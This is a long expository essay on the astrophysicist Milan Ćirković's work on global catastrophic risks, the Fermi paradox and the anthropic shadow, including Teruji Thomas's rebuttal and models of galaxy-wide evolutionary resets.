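# Milan Ćirković on global catastrophic risks, the anthropic shadow and the Fermi paradox

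## Ćirković's career and the puzzle of the silent Galaxy

Milan M. Ćirković (born 1971) is a Serbian astrophysicist and philosopher of science. He studies how likely a civilisation is to perish in a catastrophe and why astronomers have found no civilisation besides the human one. Most researchers treat these questions separately, but he connects them. The Galaxy is so old and large that it seems to have room for many older civilisations, yet nobody has seen a sign of any. Researchers call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. Its explanation matters for humanity's future. If other civilisations are missing because they destroy themselves, or because impacts and exploding stars destroy them, humanity probably faces a similar risk.

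Ćirković studied theoretical physics in Belgrade, then took a master's degree in earth and space sciences and a doctorate in physics at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, according to the Center for the Study of Bioethics' profile *Milan M. Ćirković*. He is a research professor at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade and has held a post in physics at the University of Novi Sad. He was also a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for research on long-term risks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the institute, which closed in April 2024. According to Capeia's profile *Milan Ćirković*, he has written about 200 papers and translated Richard Feynman and Roger Penrose. His papers range from dark matter to risk analysis. His speaker biography for the institute's 2008 *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* identifies their common thread as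 the nature of time and the growth of entropy, the measure of disorder.

### The far future of intelligence

That thread is clearest in Ćirković's early work on physical eschatology, the study of the far future of the universe and of life in it. In 1986, the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler claimed that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. In *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, Ćirković and Bostrom dropped the claim that it must arise and kept the rest as a conjecture that observation could refute. As they read it, the conjecture requires at least one intelligent species to go on computing forever, so it would be false in a universe where every such species eventually dies out, even if others replace it.

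Surveys of distant supernovae had indicated in 1998 that vacuum energy makes up about 70% of the energy density of the universe. The cosmological constant, Λ, represents this energy in Einstein's equations. Expansion dilutes matter but not vacuum energy, so vacuum energy comes to dominate and the expansion becomes exponential. Distances then grow as e^(Ht), where H approaches c√(Λ/3). Every observer has a horizon, about 17 billion light-years away on present values, and galaxies outside the observer's supercluster pass beyond it and become unreachable. Only a finite stock of gas, stars and black holes remains. Computation ends when that stock runs out, so the conjecture fails for any single universe with a positive Λ.

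Ćirković and Bostrom saw one way out, which was to leave our universe. In some theories of the early universe, ours is one bubble among many, and a sufficiently advanced civilisation might reach another through a wormhole. It would need to evolve and build the wormhole before exponential expansion set in. This condition is hard to meet, since the paper's own figures place the changeover 2 to 4 billion years ago, long before human technology. If travel between bubbles is possible, a civilisation from some much older bubble should also already be here, which is the Fermi paradox on the scale of a multiverse. Ćirković and Bostrom suggested that new bubbles may form faster than any civilisation can colonise them, dN_C/dt < dN_D/dt, where N_C is the number of colonised bubbles and N_D the number of all bubbles. As written, the inequality only keeps the colonised share below one. For that share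 to become negligible, the bubbles have to multiply much faster than the colonies.

### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Running out of usable energy is a remote danger, and Ćirković has also worked on nearer ones. He and Bostrom edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a volume they trace back to his stay in Oxford in 2004. They used "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a worldwide scale. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's web page *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not count, but one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. The editors saw no need for a sharp line in between.

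Existential risk is a much narrower category than global catastrophic risk. The idea comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), which defines it as a risk that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a global catastrophe but nowhere near an existential one.

Specialists in volcanoes, pandemics and nuclear weapons had mostly worked apart, and the editors wanted a single field. They pointed out that a large asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate. They also argued that nobody can divide scarce money and attention sensibly without comparing the dangers.

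Baum (2009), reviewing *Global Catastrophic Risks* for the journal *Risk Analysis*, counted 25 authors and 22 chapters. After a background part on method and bias, the book divides the risks into those from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The contributors included the judge Richard Posner, who argued from cost-benefit analysis that society spends far too little on survival, and Peter Taylor of the insurance market Lloyd's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, wrote one chapter on cognitive biases and another on AI, which the editors placed under unintended consequences. In the AI chapter, he argued that AI might destroy humanity or, if its makers got it right, protect humanity from every other risk in the book. It was unusual in 2008 for an Oxford University Press book to include a chapter on this subject, and Baum welcomed it because the subject had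 so little institutional support. He would have liked a chapter on biodiversity loss, and he thought some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others.

Ćirković's own chapter dealt with observation selection effects, biases that arise because only some situations contain observers who can collect evidence. It was an early statement of the problem he later called the anthropic shadow. The chapter also discussed danger from extraterrestrial civilisations. Ćirković treats the lack of any sign of such civilisations as evidence about the same catastrophic risks, so the topic was not the digression it would have been for most contributors.

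### The paradox in numbers

Ćirković sets out the basic argument in the Nautilus essay *Our Attitude Toward Aliens Proves We Still Think We're Special* (2018). The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across. At 1% of the speed of light, a spacefaring species would need about 10 million years to cross it, and the Galaxy is more than a thousand times older than that. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), the astrophysicist Michael Hart, whose 1975 paper began the modern debate, assumed a tenth of the speed of light and estimated that spreading through the Galaxy would take 650,000 years, or 2 million at most.

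A short crossing time matters only if somebody could have set out long ago. For this, Ćirković relies on Charles Lineweaver's 2001 calculation in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which stars make slowly, so the earliest stars had few rocky planets or none. Stars very rich in heavy elements tend to have giant planets on close orbits, and Lineweaver assumed that these giants destroy any Earth-like planet as they move inward. He therefore multiplied the chance that a star forms an Earth-like planet by the chance that the planet survives. Combining this with the history of star formation, he estimated that Earth-like planets are on average 6.4 billion years old, 1.8 ± 0.9 billion years older than Earth, and that about three quarters of them are older than Earth.

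At 1% of the speed of light, a spacecraft could cross the Galaxy 180 times in 1.8 billion years. Even at the low end of Lineweaver's error range, it would have time for 90 crossings.

This is why "they have not arrived yet" is a weak answer. Rasmus Bjork proposed it in 2007 after simulating the exploration of the Galaxy by probes that cannot copy themselves. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox – The Last Challenge for Copernicanism?*, replied that even Bjork's exploration times are short compared with the age gap, so the answer works only if something delayed the start. Since a single early civilisation would have been enough to reach us by now, every civilisation must have begun expanding very recently for the answer to hold, a coincidence that would itself need explaining.

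Lineweaver's calculation has weaknesses. He had data on only 32 stars with close-in giant planets, and he assumed that the chance of forming an Earth-like planet rises in proportion to a star's heavy elements. He conceded that a sharp threshold would shift the ages. His figure is for the whole universe, but Ćirković quotes it for the Milky Way. To infer old civilisations from old planets, Ćirković also needs Copernicanism, the working assumption that Earth and its observers are not special in place, time or kind. If evolution elsewhere takes about as long as it took here, the typical civilisation has a head start on us of nearly two billion years.

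### Which assumption to give up

The weak version of the paradox concerns only the absence of visitors. The strong version, which Ćirković prefers and often calls the Great Silence, is that astronomers see no trace of any other civilisation anywhere in the past light cone, the whole region of space and time from which light could have reached Earth. Such traces would include signals and engineering on the scale of stars. Ćirković compares the problem to Olbers' paradox, which asks why the night sky is dark if stars fill the universe. There too, the observation was simple and the error lay in an unquestioned assumption.

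In his 2009 review, Ćirković looks for the equivalent assumption and names five candidates. Naive realism holds that the world is much as we observe it, so an apparently empty sky is empty. Naturalism holds that life and mind have natural causes. Copernicanism holds that our place in the universe is typical, though Ćirković cautions that "typical" does not mean "random", since a random point in the universe would almost certainly lie between galaxies. Gradualism is the geologists' rule that the processes at work today also explain the past. Non-exclusivity is a preference for explanations with few independent causes. If one civilisation destroys itself in a nuclear war, that does not explain why the others are silent, and if they all do so separately, the explanation needs as many causes as there are civilisations.

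Ćirković then sorts the proposed solutions by the assumption each one gives up. The review has three main classes, and his book *The Great Silence* (2018) adds a fourth.

Solipsist solutions give up realism by holding that extraterrestrials are here, or at least in view, and humans fail to notice them. In the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, advanced civilisations have agreed to leave newcomers alone. Ćirković objects that the hypothesis cannot be tested if these civilisations can hide so well, and that all of them, across the entire Galaxy, would have to follow the same policy.

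Rare-Earth solutions require giving up Copernicanism. Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued in 2000 that microbes are common but that complex life needs rare conditions, including a large moon and a giant planet like Jupiter to deflect comets. Ćirković answers with simulations by Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones, in which such a giant planet often increases the number of impacts.

Neocatastrophic solutions reject gradualism and explain the silence by sudden events that stopped other civilisations or held them back. In one example, self-copying probes hunt down young civilisations, either because somebody built them as weapons or because copying errors turned them into weapons. The idea is grim but simple, since a single lineage of machines could silence the whole Galaxy. Ćirković's own phase-transition hypothesis is also neocatastrophic.

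Logistic solutions, the class the book adds, rest on physical, economic or metabolic limits that any civilisation would meet. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum (who reviewed the 2008 volume) proposed in 2009 that rapid expansion exhausts resources, so lasting civilisations stay compact and grow slowly. Ćirković had doubted this in his own review, because it requires similar restraint everywhere and does not explain why we see no engineering works from such old societies.

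In 2009 he thought gradualism was by far the easiest assumption to give up, since geologists had already relaxed it after linking the dinosaurs' extinction to an asteroid. He also admitted that no known solution met all his requirements. The grades in his book *The Great Silence* are harder to reconcile with that preference. In a review, Broderick (2019) reports that Ćirković grades 36 hypotheses from A to F, failing nine and giving only one an A-minus. The A-minus goes to the "Gaian window", in which only a few Earth-like planets ever develop the feedbacks between life and climate that keep them habitable. This is a rare-Earth hypothesis, so accepting it means giving up Copernicanism.

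Reviewers liked the book more than its solutions. Broderick called it marvellous. CERN Courier's review *The Great Silence* (2018) was also warm, but its reviewer found each solution crazy-sounding, very unlikely or insufficient, and complained that Ćirković leaves a key idea, the Kardashev scale, to a footnote. The scale ranks civilisations by energy use: Type I draws on a planet, Type II on a star and its planets, and Type III on a galaxy.

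The sharpest criticism came from Jason Wright (2018), an astronomer who searches for alien technology. In his review *Milan M. Ćirković: The Great Silence*, he wrote that Ćirković asserts without defending them the premises that some ancient civilisation would by now have come close to the top of Kardashev's scale, and that humans would have noticed. Wright pointed out that Ćirković himself likes to quote Kardashev's remark that nobody has found extraterrestrials because nobody has really looked. The second premise matters more, because without it there is no established silence to explain. Wright added that Ćirković presents Lineweaver's ideas with little indication of how widely astronomers accept them, and engages too little with social science.

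### Gray's objection and Ćirković's reply

Robert Gray, who spent years searching for radio signals from other worlds, had already disputed both the paradox's name and its logic in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, published in *Astrobiology* in 2015. He went back to the 1950 lunch at Los Alamos where Fermi asked "where is everybody?". Three of Fermi's companions described the lunch in letters in 1984. Herbert York remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. None of the three remembered him doubting that extraterrestrials exist. The inference "they are not here; therefore they do not exist" was Hart's, and Tipler extended it in 1980 by arguing that self-copying machines could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. The phrase "Fermi paradox"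 first appeared in print in 1977.

Gray also denied that there is a paradox. Hart's argument shows at most that one of its premises is false. The false premise could be that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among their worlds, or that they would stay for millions or billions of years. The debate carried into politics in 1981, when Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler as he cut off NASA's funds for SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

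Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, was impatient with the point about names. He noted that astronomers still study planetary nebulae, which have nothing to do with planets. If Fermi thought only of the difficulty of travel, he had found one solution among many. The Great Silence does not depend on travel, because a civilisation that never left home could still be visible from afar. Paradoxes in physics, such as Olbers' paradox, also need not be strict logical contradictions.

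The reply answers Gray's objection to the name and his doubts about travel, but it is less effective against his other complaint, that the search has barely begun. Ground-based telescopes can observe a radio window from 1 to 10 gigahertz. By Gray's count, surveys of much of the sky had covered 0.3 gigahertz of it, and targeted searches of 800 stars had covered 2 gigahertz. In a later version for *Scientific American*, *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, he noted that a typical search covers a patch of sky no bigger than the Moon at any moment.

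Ćirković instead emphasises that astronomers have looked for Type III civilisations in many other galaxies and found none. A civilisation running on the energy of a whole galaxy should give off waste heat that infrared telescopes can detect, even if it isn't trying to communicate, and Ćirković has long urged SETI to prioritise searching for this heat over radio messages. The results are strong evidence against galaxy-wide industries, but very little evidence against civilisations that use the output of a single star or less.

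## Whether survivors underestimate past catastrophes

Ćirković thinks we may misjudge how often asteroids or supervolcanoes endanger life if we estimate it by counting past cases on Earth, because nobody can live on a planet whose history includes a fatal event. He first used this idea against the rare-Earth hypothesis. Its supporters held that Earth's catastrophes had been mild enough for complex life to survive, yet severe enough to clear away old groups of animals and make room for new ones. They concluded that intelligent life should be rare, because most planets would have too many catastrophes or too few.

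In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), Ćirković agreed that humans owe their existence to some luck. The asteroid that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' age was 10 to 20 km across, and a much smaller or larger one would not have led to humans today. But observers on any planet would find similar luck in their past, and without humans some other intelligent species might have evolved here. Earth's record therefore cannot show whether planets like Earth usually fare better or worse. Ćirković wanted astronomers to study other planetary systems instead. Tau Ceti, a nearby star about twice as old as the Sun, seems to have about ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material around it, so any Earth-like planet there probably suffers heavier bombardment.

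His chapter in the 2008 volume applied the idea to risk analysis. The fullest statement is *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), which Ćirković wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The anthropic shadow is the range of past catastrophes that observers could not find in their own history, because those catastrophes would have prevented them from existing. The three argued that it leads analysts to underestimate the danger of such catastrophes.

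### The single-catastrophe model

Let P be the probability that a supervolcano erupts during some period of the past, and Q the probability that humanity's line survives if it does. People can then be here in two ways. Either there was no eruption, with probability 1 − P, or there was one and their ancestors survived it, with probability PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the eruption happened, given that people exist, is

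PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is never larger than P. Dividing P by it gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter, (1 − P + PQ)/Q.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which on one speculative hypothesis cut humanity to about 1,000 people. They set P, the probability of such an eruption, at 0.5 per million years and Q, the probability of surviving it, at 0.1. Of 100 planets under these conditions, 50 would have no eruption, and five of the other 50 would keep their inhabitants. Five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 1/11, would then have an eruption in their past. The true probability of 1/2 is 5.5 times as high, and they concluded that the real risk would be 5.5 times "our initial estimate".

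The factor rises towards 1/Q, which is 10 here, as eruptions become rarer. It also grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If nobody can survive an event, no inhabited planet has a record of one, however common the event is. For such events, they wrote, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

### Which hazards the shadow might affect

Ćirković and colleagues gave three conditions for the bias, and supervolcanoes fit them best. The hazard must have been capable of destroying humans or their ancestors, its frequency must be uncertain, and estimates of that frequency must come mainly from Earth's own record.

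The argument applies less well to asteroids and comets. Craters on the Moon also record impacts, although researchers cannot yet date enough of them, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about 4 billion years ago. More importantly, astronomers can now find dangerous asteroids directly with telescopes. They can also count supernovae in other galaxies and use the stars around the Sun to estimate how often one might pass close to it. For nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI, there are hardly any statistics from deep history for this bias to distort.

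The 2010 paper offers a plot of known impact craters by size and age as possible evidence of the shadow. Very large, recent craters are missing, and the crater from the end of the dinosaurs' age is the one clear outlier. If a 100 km object had hit Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its crater. But the plot is weak evidence, because very large impacts are so rare that there would probably be none in the last million years even if impacts had never killed anyone.

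### Particle colliders and the late birth of Earth

The bias would matter most for events that no one survives. Physicists have considered three ways a particle collider might destroy the Earth. It might make a small black hole. It might make a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into its own kind. Or it might shift the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

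In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders were unlikely to trigger vacuum decay, because cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with far more energy than any collider could reach, and both bodies have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković objected in 2007 that this argument ignores observation selection. If the vacuum had decayed here, no one would be alive to notice, so on this view the Earth's survival is no evidence that the risk is low. The 2010 paper made the same objection to the official safety study for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva.

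The objection does not affect Hut and Rees's other point, that nature produces dangerous collisions far more often than a collider does. Ćirković and colleagues accepted this. The comparison limits how much a collider can add to the natural risk, but someone still has to show that the natural risk is small.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had found a way to do so without relying on Earth's survival. For black holes and strangelets, they looked at bodies whose destruction would have left humans alive. The other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, are all still there, and so are many stars more than 10 billion years old. Nobody could see vacuum decay coming, so for that they used the date of Earth's formation.

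Suppose such a decay strikes any given place once every τ years on average. A region then survives for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). The share of observers whose planet formed at time t is proportional to f(t)·e^(−t/τ), where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets form. The time observers need to evolve multiplies this by the same factor for every t, so it doesn't affect the distribution. If τ were short, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. Because Earth formed late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out a τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

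An earlier safety report for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had suggested that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the collider risk below one in a trillion per year.

### Thomas's rebuttal

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that there was any bias to avoid. Thomas starts from the principle that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it does not matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

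Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, resembles the 2010 model. Before each generation on Earth there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack belongs to a late generation. He counts the past eruptions, none of which ended life, and wants to estimate P. Thomas argues that Jack should expect P to be close to the frequency he has counted, and starts his argument with an ordinary coin.

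Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of heads. Each time it lands heads, his dog barks with a known probability, but today the dog stays quiet throughout. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. If Q is the chance that the dog stays quiet after any one head, it stays quiet through h heads with probability Q^h, whatever the coin's bias. An eruption that happens not to be fatal is like a head after which the dog doesn't bark.

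Thomas then imagines Jill, who belongs to a civilisation on Mars that no volcano on Earth can harm. She studies Earth's history and finds the same eruptions as Jack. A fatal eruption would not have stopped her from looking, so no anthropic shadow hides Earth's past from her, and she can treat the eruptions as Jacob treats his tosses. Jack and Jill can share everything they know about Earth, the eruptions and each other. The only difference left between them is that he is Jack and she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so if Jill may trust the observed frequency, Jack may too.

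The step from the coin example to the Mars example is the easiest to dispute. Unlike the coin toss, a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who ever live. On some theories, people who find out which person they are should shift their belief towards worlds with fewer people, so Jill could no longer match her expectations to the known chance of an eruption. Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and he would not give up that rule to settle what people should think when they have no idea who they are.

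His diagnosis of the error has three steps:

- Life has survived for a long time, which is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare.
- Given that life survived, its record probably contains fewer such events than the true rate would produce, so the observed frequency understates the rate.
- The two effects cancel, and the best estimate is close to the observed frequency.

The bias argument includes the second step but omits the first. To see how much this matters, suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, knows that Q = 0.1, and is deciding between P = 1/2 and P = 1/11.

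| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 11 periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 |
| Chance of both | 0.00054 | 0.039 |

Given survival, a single eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, which is the anthropic shadow effect. But survival itself favours the lower rate, 1/11, by about 280 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, exactly the odds Jack would get for a harmless event that happened once in 11 periods.

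If the true chance is 1/2, survivors will on average find eruptions in only 1/11 of their past periods, so 5.5 is the correct ratio of the true chance to the average frequency they find. It does not follow that survivors who find a frequency of 1/11 should multiply it by 5.5 to estimate the true chance. In the 2010 model, P is known from the start and does not need to be estimated from history, and the result, 1/11, is the probability that an eruption lies in our past.

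The same reasoning applies when Q = 0. A record with no fatal eruptions is then strong evidence that they are rare, although zero is surely too low an estimate of how often they occur. Thomas compares this to a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

The 2010 paper's own model of repeated disasters agrees with him. It has N time slots, in each of which a disaster may occur. In the notation used above, the probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

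(N choose k) · P^k · (1 − P)^(N−k) · Q^k.

P and Q appear in separate factors, so the deadliness of the disasters has no effect on the estimate of P. Ćirković and colleagues gave every value of P and Q equal prior weight and plotted the case of two disasters in four slots. The mean estimate of P is then (k + 1)/(N + 2) = 3/6 = 0.5, the same as if the disasters were harmless. (Their formula for the final distribution should multiply by (1 + k)(1 + N) instead of dividing by it, but the error changes only the scale.) They also planned to simulate many worlds and expected the survivors' worlds to be a strongly biased sample. The sample would be biased because survivors would mostly live on the safer worlds, and the 5.5 leaves out this evidence.

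Thomas finds the same omission in other work. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes. If that risk were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the roughly 200,000 years they have existed, so the risk is probably far lower. They worried that this might be a selection effect, since a species may need a long time before it can study its own past. In the extreme case, where that always takes 200,000 years, human survival doesn't affect their corrected estimate. Thomas objects that the correction takes for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, which is itself evidence of a low risk. Including that evidence gives the original estimate again.

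For vacuum decay, he argues that Tegmark and Bostrom could have used the 13.7 billion years that have passed without one. That rules out a τ below 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, compared with 2.5 billion in their analysis. The survival evidence they set aside, like Earth's late formation, suggests that vacuum decay is rare, so their bound is conservative even if Thomas is right.

### What could rescue the shadow

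Defenders of the anthropic shadow need a reason to ignore the evidence of survival. They might say that people should never be surprised to exist, because they could not have observed anything else. Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests this with a form of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival were no evidence about which gun this is, the player would have no reason to keep it for a second round. Yet players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch do so about once in 1,000 games. Jonas Moss, who had argued in the comments for ignoring survival, later withdrew the argument.

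A stronger defence relies on there being many inhabited planets. If there are enough of them, some will survive whatever the rate of catastrophe, so the existence of survivors is little evidence about the rate. What a survivor should conclude then depends on how people ought to reason about their own place among observers. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes the two usual rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of a group of observers, called their reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses that make it more likely, usually those with more observers.

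Suppose Jack's 11 periods take place on a huge number of planets that all have the same unknown P. With self-indication, there is no anthropic shadow. About 280 times as many planets survive if P is 1/11 as if P is 1/2, and Jack counts this in favour of the lower rate, so he arrives at the same 72 to 1 as before. With self-sampling, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class contains only observers at the same stage of their planet's history, all of them are survivors, so only the middle row of the table counts. That row favours P = 1/2 by about 4 to 1, so the full anthropic shadow returns.

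Crisford thinks this class is too arbitrary to support the conclusion. The "same stage" could mean 4.5 billion years after a planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after language appeared. In a broader class that includes observers at other times, survival counts as evidence again, but the doomsday argument also applies. It infers that humanity's future is short because people living today would otherwise be unusually early in history. This can raise the estimate of risk, but for a reason unrelated to missing catastrophes. Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument in his book *Anthropic Bias* because it depends so heavily on the choice of reference class, and Crisford points out that the anthropic shadow has the same problem. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class containing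 only survivors of the same age is unlikely to meet that condition.

The defence also works only if P is the same on every planet. That is plausible for vacuum decay, which depends on the laws of physics, but not for volcanoes or impacts. If some planets are calm and others violent, most long-lived civilisations will be on calm ones, even among survivors of the same age. A long, quiet record is then evidence that one's own planet is calm, but not that planets in general are. Ćirković's 2007 warning against judging other planets by Earth is therefore better justified than the claim that humans underestimate the risk on Earth.

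None of the three authors appears to have published a reply to Thomas. Ćirković has continued to write about anthropic reasoning, as in *A Deflationary View of Capacities and Anthropic Thinking* (2025), but nothing in that title suggests a reply on catastrophe rates. Alexey Turchin defended the shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), before Thomas wrote. He thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries more that a disaster may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, and his main example is runaway global warming. This worry assumes that people survived by luck on a dangerous planet, and it is much weaker if long survival is evidence of a safe one.

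### Improbable theories of large risks

Even a sound estimate from the record depends on having the right theory of the hazard. Ćirković (2012), in *Small Theories and Large Risks*, notes that researchers had become interested in low-probability global catastrophes that well-established theories might allow. He considers a partly opposite case, in which an improbable theory predicts a catastrophe with high probability, and asks whether people should take such risks seriously.

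Even a theory that is probably false can add substantially to a risk estimate. A theory with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, which predicts a disaster with 10% probability, adds 1 in 10,000 to the total risk. That is 100 times as much as a trusted theory adds if it puts the risk at one in a million. The collider bound of one in a trillion per year has the same problem. If there is one chance in a million that its assumptions are wrong, and the yearly risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, the total is at least one in a billion per year. The weak point in both calculations is the probability given to the fringe theory or the mistaken assumptions, since nobody has a reliable way to decide whether a fringe theory deserves odds of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

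The 2010 paper mentions a faint possibility that large, dark objects cross Earth's path almost undetected by telescopes. If they exist, astronomers would have to look for them in the traces of past impacts, so it would matter in practice whether Earth's crater record needs a correction for the anthropic shadow.

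## Two explanations of the silence: catastrophes and frugal civilisations

If the average Earth-like planet is nearly two billion years older than Earth, many civilisations should have had a long head start on humanity. Ćirković has proposed two explanations for why nobody sees them. Catastrophes may have held back evolution across the whole Galaxy until recently, or advanced civilisations may exist but use energy so sparingly that astronomers do not notice them.

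### Carter's argument that intelligence is rare

The catastrophe explanation assumes that there were other civilisations for catastrophes to hold back. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that there are hardly any. He compared the lifetime of a star like the Sun, about 10 billion years, with the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligent beings. Nobody knows that typical time, but on Earth evolution took about 4.5 billion years, roughly half the Sun's lifetime.

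Carter assumed that a star's lifetime and the time evolution needs to produce observers are independent, since stellar physics sets one and biology the other, so they are unlikely to be nearly equal. If evolution typically needed much less time than stars live, humans should have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it typically needs far longer, so on almost every planet the star dies first. Observers exist only on the few planets where evolution happened to be fast enough, so they all find that it took less than their star's lifetime.

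*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) traces a widely used model back to this argument. In the model, evolution has to pass n hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. On planets where evolution passes all n, intelligence arrives on average after n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. If Earth stays habitable for 10 billion years, our arrival after 4.5 billion suggests about one hard step. Carter thought there were one or two. If Earth has only a billion habitable years left, the estimate rises to four or five. A longer future for life on Earth implies fewer hard steps, but *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that even a single step could be improbable enough to make intelligence extremely rare.

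The astrophysicist Mario Livio had already questioned in 1999 whether the two times were independent. Life on land needs an ozone layer, and a star's ultraviolet light affects how fast oxygen and ozone build up, so the star may partly set the pace of evolution. In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009), Ćirković, the astronomer Branislav Vukotić and the biologist Ivana Dragićević argued that if catastrophes kept interrupting evolution, Earth's 4.5 billion years do not show how slow it is. Evolution could need much less time than a star lives, the case Carter had ruled out, and still finish late.

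They also rejected a claim by Barrow and Tipler that the probability of intelligence "increases monotonically with time". They wrote that nobody would say this of a spiral shell with a pitch angle between 23° and 25°, and that intelligence deserves no special treatment. Ćirković returned to the subject in *Evolutionary Contingency and SETI Revisited* (2014). The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson had argued that evolution elsewhere would not repeat the accidents that led to humans. Ćirković thought this should be treated as a research question rather than a reason to stop searching.

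### Resets across the Galaxy

The idea of a shared catastrophe came from the astrophysicist James Annis, in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999). Gamma-ray bursts are short, intense beams of radiation emitted when very massive stars collapse or neutron stars merge. Annis suggested that bursts used to wipe out complex life throughout the Galaxy before it could become intelligent, and that they have grown rarer. Once the typical interval between bursts is long enough for intelligence to evolve, it can arise in many places at about the same time. Annis compared this to water freezing once the temperature has dropped far enough, and Ćirković calls it an astrobiological phase transition. It would provide the delay needed to explain why other civilisations have not arrived yet.

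Suppose intelligence needs 1 billion years without a reset, and resets come at random. The chance that a period of length T passes without a reset is e^(−T/τ), where τ is the mean interval between resets. If τ is 0.1 billion years, the chance of getting the required 1 billion years is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. If τ is 1 billion years, it is e^−1, or 37%. Making resets ten times rarer therefore makes the chance about 8,000 times higher.

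This can explain the silence only if the resets hit most planets at once. If each of a million planets had its own catastrophes, about 45 would get a quiet billion years even in the dangerous era, and a civilisation from just one of them could be enough to fill the Galaxy. If every reset hits the whole Galaxy, all the planets share a single 1 in 22,000 chance of a quiet billion years.

Ćirković and colleagues simulated a million habitable planets of the same age in a Galaxy 12 billion years old. They randomly assigned each planet the time evolution needs there, from 100 million to 10^16 years, with every power of ten equally likely. Bursts became rarer by a factor of e every 5 billion years, and each burst reset each planet with probability Q. The number of planets that had produced intelligence rose smoothly at low Q but in steps at high Q, with pauses of about a billion years. Vukotić and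 Ćirković (2007), in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, used Lineweaver's estimates of planet ages instead of a single age and found similar plateaus when Q was 0.99.

The steps show that shared catastrophes can correlate the histories of different planets, so Carter cannot simply assume that those histories are independent. The steps don't show that intelligence is common, and Ćirković and colleagues did not claim that it is. Their simulation assumes a range of evolutionary times in which about a quarter are shorter than the age of the Galaxy, which is much more generous than Carter would have accepted.

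The timing is a bigger problem if the phase transition is to solve the Fermi paradox. Even if planets are reset together, evolution can take longer on some than on others. If it takes a billion years after the last reset, a planet where it runs 1% faster finishes 10 million years early, which is long enough to cross the Galaxy at 1% of the speed of light. The transition is also slow, since at the simulation's rate of decline, bursts take 11.5 billion years to become ten times rarer.

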